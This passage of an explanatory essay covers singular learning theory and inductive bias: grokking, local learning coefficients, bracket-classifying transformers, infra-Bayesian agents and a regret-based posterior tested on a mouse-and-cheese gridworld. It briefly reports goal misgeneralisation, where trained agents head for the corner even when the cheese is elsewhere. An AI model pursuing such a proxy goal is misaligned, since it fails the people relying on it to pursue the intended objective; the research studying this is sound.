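after $n$ examples. If $p$ is $10^{-30}$, this is about 12% for 600 examples and 23% for 300, and it gives no guarantee for 30. With enough data, guessing must become accurate, and so must any other method that generalises well. Similar accuracy on large training sets is therefore weak evidence that two learners share a prior.

### A case where guessing fails

Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing can be much worse than gradient descent. Their task is to recover a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In one experiment the table was five by five and had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. Fifteen sums left ten of the table's 25 dimensions undetermined. The model computes its table by multiplying matrices of weights, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them.

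As the matrices get wider, random weights stop favouring low-rank tables, and guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The proof covers linear and tanh units, among others. Each entry of the table is a sum over many hidden units, so in the limit the entries become independent draws from a normal distribution. The data then give no information about the part of the table they leave undetermined.

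Gradient descent favours these solutions if it starts from small weights. An earlier theorem shows that, given suitable measurements, it nearly recovers the table in two-layer linear networks. The useful bias here comes from training and is absent from the initialisation prior. However, in a very wide linear network started at the usual scale, the tangent kernel would treat all entries alike, so gradient descent would leave the part of the table that the measurements don't determine at its random starting value and do no better than guessing.

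Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so the product approaches rank one as depth grows. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers stretch it about 58 times as much. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of a bad guess falls at least as fast as 1/depth, assuming linear units, a rank-one target and weights rescaled to keep the product's size fixed.

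The result for width keeps the required closeness of fit fixed as the network widens, so a stricter requirement at each width might still restore good generalisation. The result also doesn't contradict Madhow and Wang's theorem that random fits can generalise well, because their bound weakens as the network gets wider.

### Jumps in training and jumps in the posterior

Chen and colleagues proposed a more limited link between the two kinds of learning, the **Bayesian antecedent hypothesis**. It holds that whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between them at some number of examples. The converse need not hold, since SGD may be unable to move between two solutions even if the posterior would switch.

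Chen and colleagues tested this in the network whose solutions form polygons. They ran SGD on 1,000 examples, starting each run either near a four-sided solution or from one of 400 samples from the posterior given only 100 examples. The loss fell in jumps between plateaus, which matched the values they had calculated for known solutions. The estimated LLC rose at each jump, as it should when the loss falls in a Bayesian switch. They concluded that all but two of the observed jumps had Bayesian counterparts, and the analysis of those two was inconclusive.

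But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which they had confirmed most clearly in the posterior, never appeared in training. The longest chain of jumps ended at a variant of the pentagon with one positive bias. That variant has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.0618 against 0.0482), so with enough data the posterior favours the hexagon. The hypothesis may therefore hold for each jump and still not predict where training ends.

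The hypothesis also does not easily explain the transformer stages described earlier, in which both the loss and the LLC fell. More data would not make the posterior switch in this way unless the smaller terms of the free energy formula matter or the LLC estimates are wrong.

### Grokking

Suppose a network is trained to add numbers modulo 53, so that 50 + 10 gives 7. It soon gets every sum in the training set right but fails on new ones. Much later, with no change in the data, it starts getting the new ones right too. This is called **grokking**, and it is a good case for studying whether gradient descent chooses the solutions that these measures favour, because the same run reaches two different solutions that both fit the training data.

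One explanation is that training favours different solutions early and late. Cullen and colleagues cite several theories in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed features, like a kernel method, and learns better features only after a long delay. Lyu and colleagues (2024) proved that such a change in bias can cause grokking.

The earlier model with coefficients $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$ shows how this works. Its only training example has input (1, 2) and label 2. Suppose the correct coefficients are (0, 1), all weights start at 10, and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.0005 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty makes each product $u_jv_j$, which would otherwise stay constant, shrink as

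$$u_jv_j = 100\,e^{-0.002t}.$$

As the product shrinks, the fit moves from the kernel-like solution (0.4, 0.8) towards (0, 1). The table shows how the model's output changes for the new input (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 0.

| Training time | Error on the training example | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0012 | About 1% of its starting value | 0.40 |
| 2,300 | Close to zero | 0.39 |
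| 3,450 | Close to zero | 0.26 |
| 4,600 | Close to zero | 0.10 |
| 5,760 | Close to zero | 0.03 |

The model fits its training example almost at once but takes millions of times longer to generalise. If the weights start at 0.1 instead, the output for (1, 0) is about 0.1 from the first fit onward, so there is little grokking. If we remove the penalty, the delayed generalisation never happens.

The weight penalty, not the LLC, causes the switch in this example. Every exact fit to the single training example has an LLC of 1/2, including (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1).

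Singular learning theory offers another explanation, in which the memorising solution has a higher LLC than the generalising one. A Bayesian learner would then favour the generalising solution, and SGD reaches it late because moving between the two takes time. Cullen and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 53, using a network with 1,024 hidden units and averaging over 100 runs. They estimated the LLC from training data alone, and it peaked and then fell as accuracy on new sums rose. A standard measure of curvature peaked at about the same time but rose again after the network had generalised, while the LLC kept falling.

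Their formulas do not support the ranking as clearly as the curves do. For this network, they give an LLC between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for generalising, the reverse of the ranking. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer's weights as frozen, while the generalising formula lets all weights vary. A generalising network that effectively uses fewer hidden units would have a lower LLC, but it would have to use at most 35 of the 1,024 units to fall below the whole memorising range. The theory also does not analyse how SGD moves between solutions.

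Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the length of the delay by analogy with chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The fitted trend was consistent with the hypothesis, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in how long those networks took to grok. In a second test, on 60 of the small polygon-forming networks, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the jumps.

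A weak result is not surprising here. The rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which is separate from the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada measured the difference and left the barrier for future work. Leaving out the 332 networks that never grokked also removed the longest delays. In a side test on a different task, the memorising network had the lower LLC, but the generalising network had a different architecture, so the two were not competing within one posterior.

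### Changing the data to change the solution

A close correlation between the LLC and generalisation would not show that one causes the other. In a grokking run, the weight penalty acts throughout training and may change both. A more informative test is to change the LLC of one solution relative to another, then train new networks from random weights and see whether which solution they reach changes as predicted, because that result cannot arise just from the LLC and generalisation following the same trend during training.

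Wang and Murfet ran such an experiment with small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training set left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Checking the nesting and comparing the two counts therefore both fit all the training data. A network's accuracy on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because the counting rule gets them all wrong.

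They first estimated how giving more weight to each of 1,024 training strings would change the LLC of networks that had learned either rule. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))", and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and a mostly negative running count, and adding more of them should raise the LLC of the counting rule. Both rules reject both types, so adding them contradicts neither rule.

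Wang and Murfet replaced some of the 200,000 training strings with generated ones of each type and trained 100 new networks on each data set.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and with more "almost nested" strings all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet then re-estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data. The "almost nested" strings had raised the LLC of the nesting rule and barely changed that of the counting rule, as planned. The "almost equal" strings had lowered both LLCs, the nesting rule's more, so the gap between them moved in the predicted direction but not in the way the method had predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation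 that assumes tiny changes.

The result is also hard to explain with a fixed prior over functions, because the added strings fit both rules and so should not have changed the odds between them. There may be no fixed prior that describes these networks. Alternatively, few networks may learn either rule exactly, and the "almost nested" strings may have ruled out many imperfect versions of the nesting rule.

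The size of the effect does not obviously match Bayesian learning either. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC changes the posterior odds by a factor of 200,000, if we ignore the smaller terms. For the posterior to favour one rule by only two to one, the LLCs would have to differ by less than 0.06. Yet on the original data some networks learned to nest and others to count. Unless the two LLCs were almost equal, SGD split the networks between the two rules much more evenly than Bayesian learning would.

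The intervention also changed more than the LLC. A network that has begun to recognise nested-looking strings will misclassify many "almost nested" ones, and correcting those errors may push it towards counting, whatever the shape of the loss around the final solutions. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by looking for two sets of added strings that cause similar errors early in training but shift the LLC gap in opposite directions. If the solutions the networks learned changed with the gap, the errors alone could not explain the difference.

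## What can training dynamics show about agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Training dynamics can show which policies training favours, at least in small environments, but not what an agent believes about its environment. In reinforcement learning, a network observes a situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Training adjusts the weights to raise the return, the total reward in an episode. If a network only predicts, we can't tell from its outputs how much came from the prior and how much from the data. An agent adds another unknown, because its actions also depend on how much it values each outcome.

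### Beliefs and values trade off

Suppose an agent can either take a sure payment worth 0.9 or try a door that may be locked, with a prize behind it. If one agent believes the door is open with probability 0.5 and values the prize at 2, trying the door is worth 1 to it. If another believes the probability is 0.25 and values the prize at 4, trying the door is also worth 1. Both agents try the door, and both would take the payment if it exceeded 1, so varying the payment doesn't distinguish them.

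New evidence seems to help distinguish the two agents. Suppose both hear a sound that is three times as likely if the door is open as if it isn't. The first agent's probability that the door is open rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so trying the door is now worth 1.5 to it. The second agent's rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so trying the door is worth 2. If we offer each agent a sure payment of 1.75 instead, only the first takes it.

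But this test assumes that a sure payment is worth the same to an agent whether or not the door is open. If $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $U(a,s)$ is the value of action $a$ in that state, then for any positive numbers $c(s)$,

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s) = \sum_s \big[P(s)\,c(s)\big]\left[\frac{U(a,s)}{c(s)}\right].$$

The products $P(s)c(s)$ are a possible set of beliefs as long as they add up to 1. Setting $c$ to 0.5 for "open" and 1.5 for "locked" turns the first agent's beliefs into the second's and doubles the value of the prize. It also makes a sure payment worth twice as much if the door is open and two-thirds as much if it is locked. An agent with these beliefs and values makes the same choices as the first agent, both before and after seeing any evidence.

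A more extreme redescription, available for any policy, is that the agent values following exactly that policy. Kosoy (2023) points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of agents, that the policy is then optimal under every prior. Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone essentially cannot reveal an agent's values.

Kosoy disagrees, because a utility function that just rewards following the policy is no shorter than the policy itself. If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, that utility function takes about as many. A goal and a prior that together take 150 bits and account for nearly the same actions are a better explanation. Kosoy proposes looking for a goal and a prior that are short to describe and under which the policy performs well.

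Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's policy almost uniquely determines its long-run values if the prior is known. A later note in the same text says that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. Even a true version would be of limited use for inferring a prior, because it assumes the prior is known.

### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

The hypotheses discussed so far each assign a single probability to every outcome. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel dropped this requirement in infra-Bayesianism, a framework they introduced in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They wanted a theory for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent in that position has few guarantees of learning anything useful.

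Their solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gives the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which this holds. It does not constrain the other bits, which may follow no computable rule. The agent has a prior over such sets, much as an ordinary Bayesian has a prior over single distributions.

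Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expected value of a quantity $f$ under a set $\Psi$ as the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. The set of distributions must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. For a coin, such a set is an interval of probabilities for heads. If that interval runs from 0.3 to 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.3, and one that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case value of 0.55.

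A single probability could explain either valuation alone, 0.3 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Together the valuations rule out a Bayesian who values money in proportion to its amount, because that agent's two valuations would add up to 1. But they don't rule out a risk-averse Bayesian, who would also pay less than the average winnings for each ticket. The trade-off between beliefs and values affects this question too.

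### A worst-case agent that acts like a Bayesian

An example from Kosoy and Appel's 2020 post shows how close the two kinds of agent can be. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". The table gives the average reward of each policy that doesn't randomise.

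| Says on heads | Says on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tails | tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| heads | tails | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| heads | heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| tails | heads | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A worst-case agent always says "tails", and so does an ordinary Bayesian who gives COPY a probability of 40%, because that policy earns 0.65 on average and the next best earns 0.55. We therefore couldn't tell the two agents apart from any record of their behaviour in this game.

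Once the coin has landed heads, the Bayesian compares only the rewards that are still possible. If the worst-case agent did the same, it would find the two answers equally good, because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and it might abandon its original plan. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by also counting the reward the agent would have earned on tails, which adds 0.5 to the average in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" then guarantees an average of 0.5, compared with only 0.25 for saying "heads".

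We could test for this difference by changing a reward in a situation that did not occur, which can change what the worst-case agent does. If REVERSE HEADS paid 2 on tails instead of 0.5, the Bayesian would still say "tails" after heads, but the worst-case agent would switch to "heads", because the policy in the table's second row would then guarantee 1. As Kosoy explains on AXRP, the update rule depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For a trained network, however, changing the reward usually means training again, and we would have to assume that the new network has the same beliefs as the old one.

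*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of such an agent for simple decision problems. The agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents when there was no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible environments. When each hypothesis was a single distribution and the agent had ordinary probabilities for the hypotheses, it behaved like a Bayesian, so ordinary Bayesian behaviour is compatible with both frameworks. The researchers programmed the sets of distributions into the agent, so its success is not evidence that reinforcement learning produces agents that use them.

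### What a regret guarantee leaves open

Regret is the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return available. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the benchmark is the best return that a hypothesis guarantees. Let $M$ be a hypothesis that gives each action a set of distributions over outcomes, and let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$. The regret of a learning algorithm $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

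$$\max_{\theta \models M}\left(T\,\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always stays within the sets that $M$ allows. This formula refers to what the algorithm does and not to how it represents anything.

Suppose lever A always pays 0.6 and, according to $M$, lever B pays between 0.5 and 0.9 on average. The best guarantee is 0.6, so an agent that always pulls A has no regret against $M$. The agent might have reached this policy by considering the whole interval, or by being certain that B pays 0.55. It might also follow a fixed rule and have no hypotheses. The same policy has no regret against any hypothesis under which B guarantees at most 0.6.

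A regret guarantee does rule out some behavior. If another hypothesis puts B's reward between 0.7 and 0.9, the agent that always pulls A has a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds. A learner with low regret against both hypotheses must sometimes try B. The guarantee therefore describes which regularities the learner can exploit.

Appel and Kosoy's bounds depend on a coefficient that measures how hard it is to earn reward and gather information at the same time. Appel and Kosoy prove that this coefficient's worst-case value is the same whether the learner's beliefs are sets or single distributions, so examining the size of the bounds would not help tell the two apart.

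Even for ordinary Bayesian agents, one common measure of regret depends on how we describe the prior. Suppose one of two boxes gives a reward of 1 every round, the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the rewarding one. An agent guesses in the first round and then knows which box to choose, so it earns an average of 99.5 over 100 rounds. If we treat the two possibilities as separate hypotheses, the best policy for each earns 100, so the agent's average regret is 0.5. If we treat them as one hypothesis, in which a coin flip at the start picks the box, no policy can average more than 99.5, so the agent's regret is zero. Kosoy points out that, in general, this kind of regret depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses, while expected utility does not.

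Kosoy also considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn according to a "frugal universal prior". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this prior as one that would favour hypotheses with short descriptions, cover realistic environments, and include only hypotheses for which a computer can feasibly find a good policy. The conjecture has no experimental support, but Kosoy sees studying these algorithms' inductive biases as one way to understand the prior. Kosoy also allows for a version of the prior made of sets, so the conjecture leaves open which kind of hypothesis a network would use.

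### A posterior over policies

We can avoid the question of beliefs by asking which policies training favours. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, revised November 2026) extends singular learning theory to this question by replacing the loss with regret. If $R(w)$ is the expected return of the policy with weights $w$, the regret is $G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$.

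Rewards do not define a likelihood, so Bayes' rule does not apply directly. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. With regret as the cost and $\varphi$ as the prior over weights, the generalised posterior after $n$ episodes is

$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w).$$

Here $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret from recorded episodes. Earlier versions of the agent produced many of these episodes, so the estimate weights each one by how much more probable it is under the new policy:

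$$G_n(w) = \frac{\rho_1 g_1 + \rho_2 g_2 + \cdots + \rho_n g_n}{n}.$$

The term $g_i$ is the optimal expected return from episode $i$'s starting point minus the return the agent got. The factor $\rho_i$ is the ratio of the episode's probability under the new weights $w$ to its probability under the weights that produced it. If the old policy had a 10% chance of choosing the recorded actions and the new one has a 20% chance, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so researchers can compute the posterior without a model of the environment, and the posterior does not represent beliefs about the environment.

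The main theorem gives the free energy of a small region $U$ around a local minimum $w_0$ of the regret:

$$F_n(U) = nG_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n + o_P(\log n).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\log n$. The trade-off is the same as in supervised learning, so a simple policy with high regret can at first have more posterior weight than a more complex policy with lower regret, then lose it as episodes accumulate.

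Suppose two policies have LLCs of 28 and 126 and their regrets differ by 0.1. If we ignore the smaller terms, the posterior switches to the more complex policy after about 8,900 episodes. Doubling every reward would roughly halve that number, because it would double the difference in regret and leave the LLCs unchanged. The switching point therefore depends on the units of reward, which the engineers choose.

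### The theorem's conditions

The theorem requires that policies depend analytically on the weights and that no possible episode have a higher return than the optimal expected return from its starting point. The second condition holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It can fail when results are random. If the best action gives a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, the optimal expected return is 1, but a lucky episode returns 2. The theorem therefore doesn't cover many ordinary gambles. Elliott and colleagues credit Edmund Lau with finding an error in their original version of the second condition.

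At policies that are only locally optimal, the theorem also requires the estimated regret to vary little where the true regret is close to its local minimum. At the best policies, the condition about returns guarantees this, but at other policies researchers have to check it separately. The check matters because the theory is meant to explain why training pauses at policies that are not the best.

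Elliott and colleagues predict from the theorem that training will move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that the LLC will rise at each step. The prediction is by analogy, because they match $n$ to the number of episodes gradient descent has used but describe the exact relationship between their posterior and gradient descent as an open challenge.

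### The mouse and the cheese

They tested the prediction on a mouse that searches for cheese in a 13 × 13 grid. Walls around the edge leave 121 open cells, so there are 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns a reward for reaching the cheese. Each extra step multiplies the return by a discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the return is 1 if the mouse reaches the cheese in one step and 0.83 if it takes ten.

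The cheese appears in a random cell with probability $\alpha$ and in the top-left corner otherwise. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable when high returns follow them. The environment has so few states that they could calculate the regret of every checkpoint exactly.

In the runs with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, training typically paused at two policies before reaching the best one. The table gives the average LLC estimates for 25 independent runs, with six checkpoints in each phase.

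| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as predicted. This is good evidence for the pattern in this environment, but weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because gradient descent may simply take longer to learn a policy that responds to the cheese's position. The estimates also come from a network with ReLU units, which are not analytic. The network's output layer can never give an action a probability of exactly 1, so it can only approach an optimal policy.

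The pause at phase 2 still tells us about the network's preferences. The policy in phase 3 does at least as well wherever the cheese is, including in the corner, so return alone can't explain a preference for the corner policy. When the cheese is always in the corner during training ($\alpha = 0$), both policies are optimal, and the preference is strong enough to determine the final policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had found that networks trained this way head for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The LLCs in the table don't directly explain that result, since they describe the regret when $\alpha = 0.6$.

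The phases also depend on the training set-up. If the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere ($\alpha = 1$), nothing favours the corner and the first two phases do not appear. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, training skipped phase 2. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of training steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2:

$$-180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}.$$

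For $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives about 670 steps when $\gamma = 0.97$ and about 1,670 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula was within about 9% of every run. They had expected that placing the cheese at random more often would increase the incentive to leave phase 1, but in the fitted formula it delays the move. So the incentive to change policy does not by itself determine when the policy changes.

### Falling complexity with the same behaviour

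In every run, the LLC estimate fell gradually during the second half of phase 3, although the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The direction of the change agrees with the free energy formula, which favours lower LLC when regret is equal.

The estimates in the table therefore describe the policies as these networks represented them at those points in training. Someone who saw only the mouse's movements would not detect the change.

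### Common or valuable

Training itself has a version of the trade-off between beliefs and values. Suppose half of all episodes are of type A, with a prize of 2, and half are of type B, with a prize of 1. Now make type A half as common and double its prize to 4. Type B then makes up 75% of episodes, and we reduce its prize to 2/3. Each type contributes the same amount to the expected return as before, whatever the policy:

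$$0.5 \times 2 = 0.25 \times 4, \qquad 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The two cases therefore have the same regret at every setting of the weights, and the same LLCs and average gradient. Only the noise in training differs, because rare episodes with large rewards make the updates more erratic. If a network learns to handle type A first, the regret landscape cannot show whether that is because type A is common or because its rewards are large.

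An LLC estimate also cannot show whether an agent's hypotheses are single distributions or sets. The estimate depends on the weights and the regret, which are the same under either description of the agent's reasoning. The gridworld could not settle the question anyway, because the mouse always sees the whole grid and its moves have predictable results, so there is little for it to have beliefs about.

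An experiment on beliefs would have to hide something from the agent, such as the position of the cheese. No policy could then take the shortest path in every episode, but the theorem currently requires an optimal policy that is certain to get the best return from every starting point. Elliott and colleagues say that relaxing this condition will require new techniques.
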